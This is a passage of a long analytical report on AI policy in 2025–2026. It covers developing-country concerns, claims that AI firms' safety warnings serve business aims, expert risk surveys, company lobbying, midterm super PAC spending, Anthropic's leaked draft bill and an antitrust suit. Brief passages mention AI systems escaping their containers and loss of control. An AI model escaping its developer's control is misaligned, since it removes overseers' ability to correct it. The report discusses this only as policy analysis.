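The parallel fits limits on open-weight models best, because adapting a published model is the step most developing countries can afford. It fits rules for frontier developers much less well, because hardly any developing country except China has a company near the frontier, and such rules would bind the American leaders first. Chang was also defending government intervention, so his argument supports India's subsidies for computing power more directly than it supports leaving AI companies unregulated.

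The economist Douglas Irwin objected that Chang looked only at countries that had grown rich, so he could not show that protection had made them rich. The same doubt applies to AI, because American companies may owe their lead more to money, chips and skilled staff than to the absence of rules.

Nuclear technology is a closer precedent for withholding technology on safety grounds. The Envoy article, whose author once worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to spread peaceful nuclear science but left advanced knowledge in a few states. India never joined the treaty and regards it as discriminatory. According to South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, India is similarly suspicious of rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems and opposes norms that would lock in unequal obligations.

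But an unequal rule can protect the countries it treats unfairly. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason, but countries without nuclear weapons have gained from their limited spread. An AI rule would be easier to defend if it came with a reliable promise of access to the technology's peaceful uses, the part of the nuclear bargain that the Envoy author thinks rich states neglected.

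So far, the clearest cases of withholding come from national security policy, such as American export controls on AI chips. Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, said India was dissatisfied with its classification under a Biden-era rule on chip exports, which the Trump administration has since scrapped (Lokmat Times). A government can require tests of frontier models without denying anyone chips. But some people support both policies, including Amodei, who supports denying chips to China, so officials in other countries have some reason to wonder how far the controls would extend.

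### Countries with the least protection

Developing countries would also suffer if AI went wrong, and they would often have fewer resources to recover. A hospital with no spare computers takes longer to recover from a cyberattack. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many poor countries waited months longer than rich ones for vaccines, and they might wait again after an engineered outbreak. Developing countries also rely mostly on models built abroad, which their own regulators can rarely inspect or correct.

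Several people from these countries therefore want more safety work. eTrade for all reported that Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group Digital Futures Lab in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides". On this view, developing countries need help to evaluate AI systems, write standards for buying them and report incidents. The Indian think tank NatStrat argues that India needs international rules on models that could help terrorists make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It adds that future systems may be hard to control, and that weak global governance would have major consequences for India.

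At the New Delhi summit, ministers and AI safety experts met to discuss how developing economies could shape safety standards together instead of remaining "rule-takers", according to NeGD, an Indian government agency. Someone can want strict tests for dangerous models and still object when a few rich countries design them alone.

Strict rules in the United States could protect people in Kenya at little cost to the Kenyan government, because the same company serves both countries. But they could also delay products that Kenyans need more than Americans do. A medical chatbot is more useful where doctors are scarce, so both a delay and a disaster may harm a poor country more.

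### Who gains from speaking for the developing world?

According to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way*, India gains influence by presenting itself as a moral voice for smaller countries. Its interests sometimes differ from theirs. India has its own model developers and gives its researchers and start-ups subsidised access to more than 38,000 advanced chips, which few of those countries can match. Alongside the summit, it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains. The columnist at CircleID found this troubling for Brazil and the rest of the Global South, though India may have decided that it could not do without American technology.

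China has a more direct interest in the complaint about withholding, since American controls keep some of the most advanced technology from its companies. It also gains partners. In July 2026 its new World AI Cooperation Organisation signed up 29 member countries, according to StratNews Global, and Xi promised AI training and cooperation centres for several groups of developing countries. KrASIA put the training offer at 5,000 places over five years, or 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, which is useful but small. Chinese organisations are also prominent in the technical bodies that write AI standards, so a wider forum does not automatically give small countries more power.

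Companies also benefit, because people still without AI are potential customers. At the July meetings in Geneva, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission to expand access to AI. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce were among its presenters. The commission's members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but no one from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, a London School of Economics professor who sits on the UN's scientific panel, signed a letter of protest. She said groups that work with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

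## Whether the companies' warnings are a business strategy

AI companies gain customers when governments promise to spread their technology. Many critics think the companies gain from frightening people too, and that this is why the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI keep describing their own products as a danger to humanity. The accusation comes in several versions:

- **Advertising.** If a model is powerful enough to threaten civilisation, it must be powerful enough to run an accounts department.
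- **Distraction.** Talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI companies already cause, such as biased decisions and lost privacy.
- **Exclusion.** Fear prepares the public for rules that only large companies can afford to follow.
- **Saving money.** Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. An agreed slowdown would reduce that spending.

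The usual example of a company promoting its product by calling it dangerous is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model, saying people might misuse it, and newspapers around the world covered the decision. Nine months later it published the whole model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders could not have told from these events whether OpenAI was being cautious or seeking publicity.

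The explanations of how warnings might serve a company's business partly conflict. A company that wants to exclude rivals needs lawmakers to write strict rules, while one that wants to distract lawmakers needs them to leave its current products alone. A company using warnings as advertising has to convince customers that its model is powerful without making them think it is unsafe to use. A company could pursue all three aims with different audiences, but evidence for one explanation can count against another.

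### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known exchange began in October 2025 with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark recalled being afraid of shapes in his bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He said he was optimistic about the technology but also deeply afraid of it.

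David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. His claims concern Anthropic's motive, its lobbying and the effect on startups.

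His strongest evidence was on lobbying. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, a California transparency law, and that it had opposed a federal plan for a ten-year block on state AI laws. But a company that sincerely feared its products would probably have taken the same positions, so they are weak evidence of its motive.

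Clark's essay also fits poorly with the claim that the warnings are meant to distract from present harms. He urged readers worried about jobs to force companies to share economic data, and to press them similarly on mental health and child safety. A company trying to hide its present harms would probably not want the public to demand data on them.

Amodei answered a week later. He said he strongly agreed with Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful uses, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise harmful ones. He argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and he pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The first argument is incomplete because some start-ups train models that compete with Anthropic's. The exemption is a better answer because it protects those start-ups as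 well as Anthropic's customers.

Some of the people who joined in had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that had invested in it. Musk, who endorsed Sacks's criticism, runs a competitor. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, broadened the attack to an "AI safety industrial complex" that he accused of using California to write laws for the whole country.

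### Critics who trust neither framing

Another group of critics wants AI regulated but doesn't want the companies to design the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, rejects every AI company's proposals for governing AI. He calls a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress "a bad joke". The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant objects that Anthropic asked for too little regulation, whereas Sacks had accused it of seeking too much.

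Karpf believes Amodei means what he says, but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also argues that Amodei supports only rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as one requiring rivals to adopt tests it already performs. Such a rule could raise rivals' costs, though probably not by much at OpenAI, since Altman promised to admit outside evaluators on the same terms.

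Karpf's objection to those evaluators is more practical. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators with desks at Anthropic earn similar salaries, he expects the money to come from people with a deep financial interest in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He says bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires their presence and can impose large fines. The law that Amodei proposed in November would add a legal requirement for the evaluators, but who should pay them would remain an open question.

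Researchers who study AI's present harms often see the promises and the warnings as a single sales pitch. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise AI will bring paradise and people who predict it will bring apocalypse both exaggerate what the technology can do. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI companies, praise the technology and then warn of its dangers.

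In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test the premises of the argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's current harms. One premise is that these warnings increase hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused the growth. They think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that more investment would not necessarily distract from current problems, because it could also pay for work on them. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has a side in this dispute too.

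Experts who fear catastrophe do not seem to ignore social harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks in late 2025. Even assuming some practical precautions, they gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The five included weapons and cyberattacks, but also inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the concentration of power. "Catastrophic" covered financial losses above $100 billion, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. Experiments have also found that ordinary readers stay just as worried about present harms after reading about extinction.

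Some critics of the warnings accept part of what the companies say. Butterick (2026), who represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, writes in *Big AI to humanity* that scenarios about rogue AI are "primarily a vessel for fear" and do not lead to realistic policy. Yet he considers it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of their containers, and says this is already happening.

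### Are outside experts just as worried?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to refute the whole accusation. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders had the same fears before they had companies, and that the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb".

On the first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently powerless, and 72% wanted society to give safety research more priority.

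The same research group, AI Impacts, ran a larger survey in 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2% for the question that Alexander quotes. The average is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

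Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Worried researchers could have been keener to take part, and only about 15% of those invited did. Self-selection can change such answers a lot. At a public event on AI's existential risk at Harvard, the audience put the risk at 50.5% on average beforehand, about three times the researchers' average.

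To limit this bias, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading venues, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to respond. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few quit in protest at questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so dedicated safety campaigners can't account for that result.

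Even on an implausibly cautious assumption, the fear would not be confined to the companies. If none of the researchers who ignored the invitation would have given a probability of 10% or more, roughly 6% to 8% of all those invited, or more than a thousand people, would still have done so.

The numbers are much less reliable as forecasts. Grace and her co-authors warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and being asked for odds of "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would have changed their answers so much, but admits that it isn't clear how many were thinking of literal extinction.

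These weaknesses matter less for the question of motive, because the survey only has to show that many people with little to sell share the fear, and it does. It doesn't quite show that they are "just as" worried as people at the companies. In 2023 the medians for researchers in industry and academia were both at least 5%, but one could have been 5% and the other 10%. Many people in industry also work at companies that don't train frontier models.

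Alexander's examples vary in strength too. Bengio is an outsider. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Yann LeCun, is a former insider. He left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and no longer has a job there to protect. LeCun isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company should be equally suspicious of LeCun's reassurance.

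Researchers may have grown more worried since those surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Warnings that came before the companies

Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with a group of safety researchers in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander links to a 62-page record of the conversation. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. He proposed something similar in September 2026.

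Musk and Altman also warned about AI before OpenAI was announced in December 2015. In 2014, Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

These dates make it very unlikely that the three men invented their fears to protect companies that did not yet exist. But a sincere belief can later serve a company's interests. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but refuses to say the same of Altman or Musk, and their statements from a decade ago don't rule out that they now stress the danger when it suits them.

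Even if the companies' leaders were sincere when they first gave these warnings, the warnings may be wrong. People who expected AI to become extraordinarily powerful were more likely than others to start AI companies, so these leaders probably had unusually high expectations from the beginning and may overestimate both the benefits and the danger.

Company leaders' recent forecasts of AI progress have held up fairly well, however. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, while superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events), AI researchers and the public all underestimated progress. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. This counts against the idea that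 leaders wildly exaggerate what their models can do, but they could still be wrong about how much harm the models will cause.

### Would it be a good plan?

Frightening the public would be a risky way to sell software, because it could lead to bans, lawsuits and hostile voters. A bank choosing an AI system to handle customers' accounts would also be put off by a warning that the system's maker may lose control of it. Tobacco companies, by contrast, spent decades denying that their product was dangerous. AI developers can also advertise how powerful their models are without mentioning danger, by publishing test scores or showing the work the models do.

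Investors are a more plausible audience for the warnings. A claim that AI could transform or destroy the world makes the potential market sound enormous, and a shareholder may hope to profit from the transformation while treating the destruction as remote. The warnings could also benefit the companies by keeping out competitors, if the resulting law were mild for incumbents and hard on new entrants. But a company that has persuaded lawmakers its product could kill everyone can't be sure they will stop at a mild law.

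The plan's weakness is therefore good evidence against a conspiracy among several companies, although companies sometimes adopt bad strategies. It is weaker evidence against opportunism, in which an executive who already believes in the danger chooses when to mention it and which remedy to recommend.

### Resignations and a share sale

People who give up money to issue a warning are easier to believe. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take equity from former employees, but he didn't know that when he refused. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably also giving up millions of dollars, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives".

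These resignations are strong evidence that the people who left were sincere, but not that the executives who stayed are, and Coxon's resignation was an accusation against those executives. A colleague still at Anthropic responded that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, according to McGreevy (2026) in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

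Employees who keep their jobs give up less by issuing warnings. The July letter on pacing that Reece quoted had 1,171 signatories from frontier companies, many of whom presumably own shares whose value a slowdown could raise or lower. They included John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a start-up that would have reason to fear rules protecting its larger rivals.

Amodei published his call for a slowdown a few days after Coxon resigned, while Anthropic was preparing its share sale and, by Karpf's account, boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The timing would fit an effort to look both powerful and responsible to investors, but it would also fit a response to staff who had just accused the company of recklessness. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the sudden alarm to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers.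 These pressures all arrived within about ten weeks, so the essay's date can't show which mattered most.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than the timing of its warnings. Anthropic postponed training its next model by about two months, which probably set it back in a close race, but it did not postpone the share sale. These choices suggest that the company takes the danger seriously enough to accept some commercial losses, but not seriously enough to put safety ahead of growth.

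### What a motive can prove

A self-interested warning is weaker evidence of danger than a disinterested one, but it is not evidence of safety. Suppose a lawmaker puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%. An independent expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The expert's warning should raise the lawmaker's estimate to about 33%. A company that profits from alarm might also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

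A company's warning should lower a lawmaker's estimate of the danger only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, which few critics claim. If the company would give the same warning in either case, the lawmaker should ignore it and look at test results, incident reports and the opinions of people with less to gain.

Sincerity is just as poor a guide to whether a rule is good. Amodei himself says that even Anthropic's voluntary safety policy risked wasting effort. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. That could happen even if the fear is sincere. A law requiring embedded evaluators could also fail for the reasons Karpf gives, however much Amodei wants it to work, or succeed even if he had proposed it only to please investors.

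## What the leading companies have lobbied for

A company's letters to lawmakers, draft amendments and political donations are easier to trace than its motives. If incumbents want safety rules because the rules protect them, they should back rules that burden entrants and resist rules that bind only incumbents. A company that mainly wants to avoid regulation would resist both kinds, but might welcome a mild national law that replaced stricter state ones. A company that puts safety first would accept strict rules even if they applied to nobody else.

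Frontier developers compete with each other as well as with start-ups, so the motives for some of their behaviour would be unclear. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law to make competitors match them. A company that supports a law covering only large developers is probably not trying to shut out start-ups, but it may still hope to raise costs for Meta or xAI.

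### Positions on the main measures

The table covers four large American developers. Plain type marks lobbying, meaning letters, drafts and requests to officials. Italics mark public positions and voluntary pledges. Preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A dash means the company has no clear position of its own on record.

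| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | *Signed the code of practice* | Asked officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves; *signed the code* | Asked for duties to fall on companies that use the models; *signed the code* | *Refused to sign the code* |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Asked for weaker enforcement, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Opposed it | Opposed it |
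| California's SB 53 (2025) | *Endorsed it* | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | *Did not back it* | *Did not back it* |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | *Criticised an early text as too broad, supported the signed version* | *Supported the signed version* | — | — |
| Federal preemption | *Opposed a ten-year block on state laws in 2025; wants a strict federal law first* | Asked the White House for it | Asked the White House for it | Lobbied for the ten-year block |
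| Massachusetts evaluation bill (2026) | Pushed for it | Took the other side | Took the other side | — |
| Frontier bills in Congress (2026) | Circulated its own draft | *Welcomed consistent federal safety requirements* | *Signed the White House accord, which allows for later legislation* | *Signed the same accord* |

None of the four backed a measure in the table that would have fallen mainly on start-ups. The closest case is the lobbying in Brussels. In a 2022 paper sent to EU officials, which Time published in 2023, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on companies that used a model in risky ways. Many of those companies are small, so this would have moved costs from incumbents to the firms that build on their models. But the large companies were asking for less regulation of themselves, and the burden on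 smaller firms would have been a side effect.

New entrants lobbied for exemptions too. Two of Wei's experts independently mentioned the French start-up Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, sought a provision exempting it from requirements. Another expert described attempts to widen the Act's open-source exemption and to raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

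OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That fits the prediction that incumbents will resist rules aimed at them. Musk was an exception. He said California should probably pass the bill, even though it would have covered xAI.

*网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Amodei's December 2026 account of Anthropic's part in SB 1047. Amodei said he had believed Governor Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. Anthropic's requests included dropping a planned state agency and limiting enforcement before any harm occurred, so the large developer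 friendliest to the bill also helped weaken it. Amodei may have been right that the bill had no chance without a large company's neutrality or support, but Newsom vetoed it anyway.

Amodei wrote that after SB 53 became law, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also wrote that he believed the company had played a key part in passing an Illinois law he considers the strongest in the country. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* supports part of this account. It describes the Massachusetts proposal, which would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

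OpenAI and Anthropic both supported New York's RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it. By then, she had moved the bill much closer to SB 53, a change that Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described as gutting it. Companies may find it easy to support a law once it no longer contains its most demanding provisions.

The ten-year block on state AI laws would have been the industry's largest victory. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how it failed that July after Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz. Supporters of preemption can point out that start-ups also find it easier to follow one law than fifty. But without a federal safety law to replace the state laws, the block would have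 removed duties from the largest developers without creating a barrier to anyone else.

### What companies say in public and in private

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. His testimony remains the best evidence that an incumbent wanted a barrier to entry, although he also said that the rules should spare smaller companies. In May 2025 he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. The AI Now Institute considers such reversals typical of an industry that spent 2023 insisting it was "pro-regulation". But if a company had wanted licensing to keep out competitors, it would have had more reason to keep asking for it as competitors multiplied.

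Wei and colleagues studied how industry influences AI policy outside the hearings. In January and February 2024 they held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

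| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

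A company can set the agenda by telling lawmakers that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or by publishing a voluntary policy that lawmakers later use as a template. The paper cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, as an example of the second method. The researchers do not treat all such influence as harmful, and most of the experts they consulted thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

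Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted it. One said that developers had no reason to seek rules that would keep competitors out because they had not yet succeeded in selling their products, though they have since. The other thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars.

The numbers reflect what informed outsiders chose to mention, so they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. People at the companies might also have explained the lobbying differently. But the paper cites other evidence that industry had far more lobbyists than its critics. In 2023, companies and trade groups hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI, and 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

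Lobbying spending gives a rough idea of each company's effort. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that in the third quarter of 2025 Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Nvidia had spent only $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. The totals include lobbying on much more than AI safety, especially at Meta. American disclosure forms list the subjects of lobbying but not which side the lobbyist took.

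### Money in the 2026 midterms

Few of Wei's experts considered donations important in early 2024, but the industry's political spending soon grew. In August 2025, several investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It began with about $100 million and campaigned for light regulation and a single set of national rules. The a16z co-founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*).

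The network's supporters argue that regulation entrenches incumbents, but Brockman, one of the network's largest donors, helps run OpenAI, which is itself an incumbent. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but it is hard to believe he would have done so if he expected safety laws to protect the company. He may expect such laws to hurt OpenAI more than they help it, or he may think they are bad for the country.

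A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in that network, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company did not allow its money to be used on elections and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. That restriction may have had little effect, because a gift for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei later described Anthropic as funding a counterweight to Leading the Future.

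By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on this election as of 6 November. Groups that favour safety rules or campaign against the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million of it, more than the $27.9 million spent by groups on the industry's side, although part of the critics' money also came from the industry. A tracker that Stan cites puts the total at $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

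The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI had said it supported the RAISE Act as signed, but six months later its president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

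After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent the most in the general election on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost despite its $4.8 million in support. Hashim (2026) noted in Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that this was the only competitive race the network had entered, while safety groups "won big". He concluded that members of Congress would fear the industry's money less and that a bill stronger than those already before Congress would probably pass early in 2027.

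*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that groups favouring faster development had struggled to turn money into victories. But the Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and most Republicans backed by either side of the dispute over AI lost. Hashim himself doubted that AI had decided many votes outside local races. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the advertising worked. Politicians may still draw the lesson Hashim expects, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

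### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had just published a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

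In October Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft, the bill that Merchant called a bad joke. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have required outside evaluations and overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In other respects it was weaker, as Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*:

- **Evaluators.** They would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them. Developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result.
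- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model crossed the bill's threshold of imminent harm, and that the harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators.
- **State powers.** State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

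Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from releasing it. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

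Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act on some points. The draft had better rules on companies' security and covered containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic's executives often discuss these dangers, so the draft was more than an attempt to escape regulation. But with state laws gone and no federal agency able to raise the standard, anyone who wanted stronger rules would have needed a new act of Congress.

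Anthropic changed its explanation of its draft AI safety bill. A spokesperson first defended it as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). He also said the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

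In December Amodei called the text less than a first draft. He said that some congressional offices had asked to see the company's framework in legislative language, that his team had gone further than it should have, and that he had not read the result. He wrote that in a serious attempt to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He took responsibility for the mistakes. His explanation is believable, but it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October. The offices that received the text also could not have known which clauses Anthropic meant.

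The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, because its main concessions would have helped the frontier developers it regulated. It is much better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit what the government could do to it. Hashim thought that hostile treatment by the Trump administration had made Anthropic protect itself. That would explain why it wanted a court involved, but not why it wanted evaluators to need no licence. In his November principles, which were much stricter than the draft, Amodei asked for licensed testers and a government power to block models. He published them only after safety advocates had attacked the draft.

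### An agreement to slow down

Safety laws usually constrain each company separately. In September, Amodei called for the leading developers to slow down together, which raises a different problem because the law normally bars competitors from agreeing to compete less.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now includes Musk's AI business. Amodei had published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying customers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

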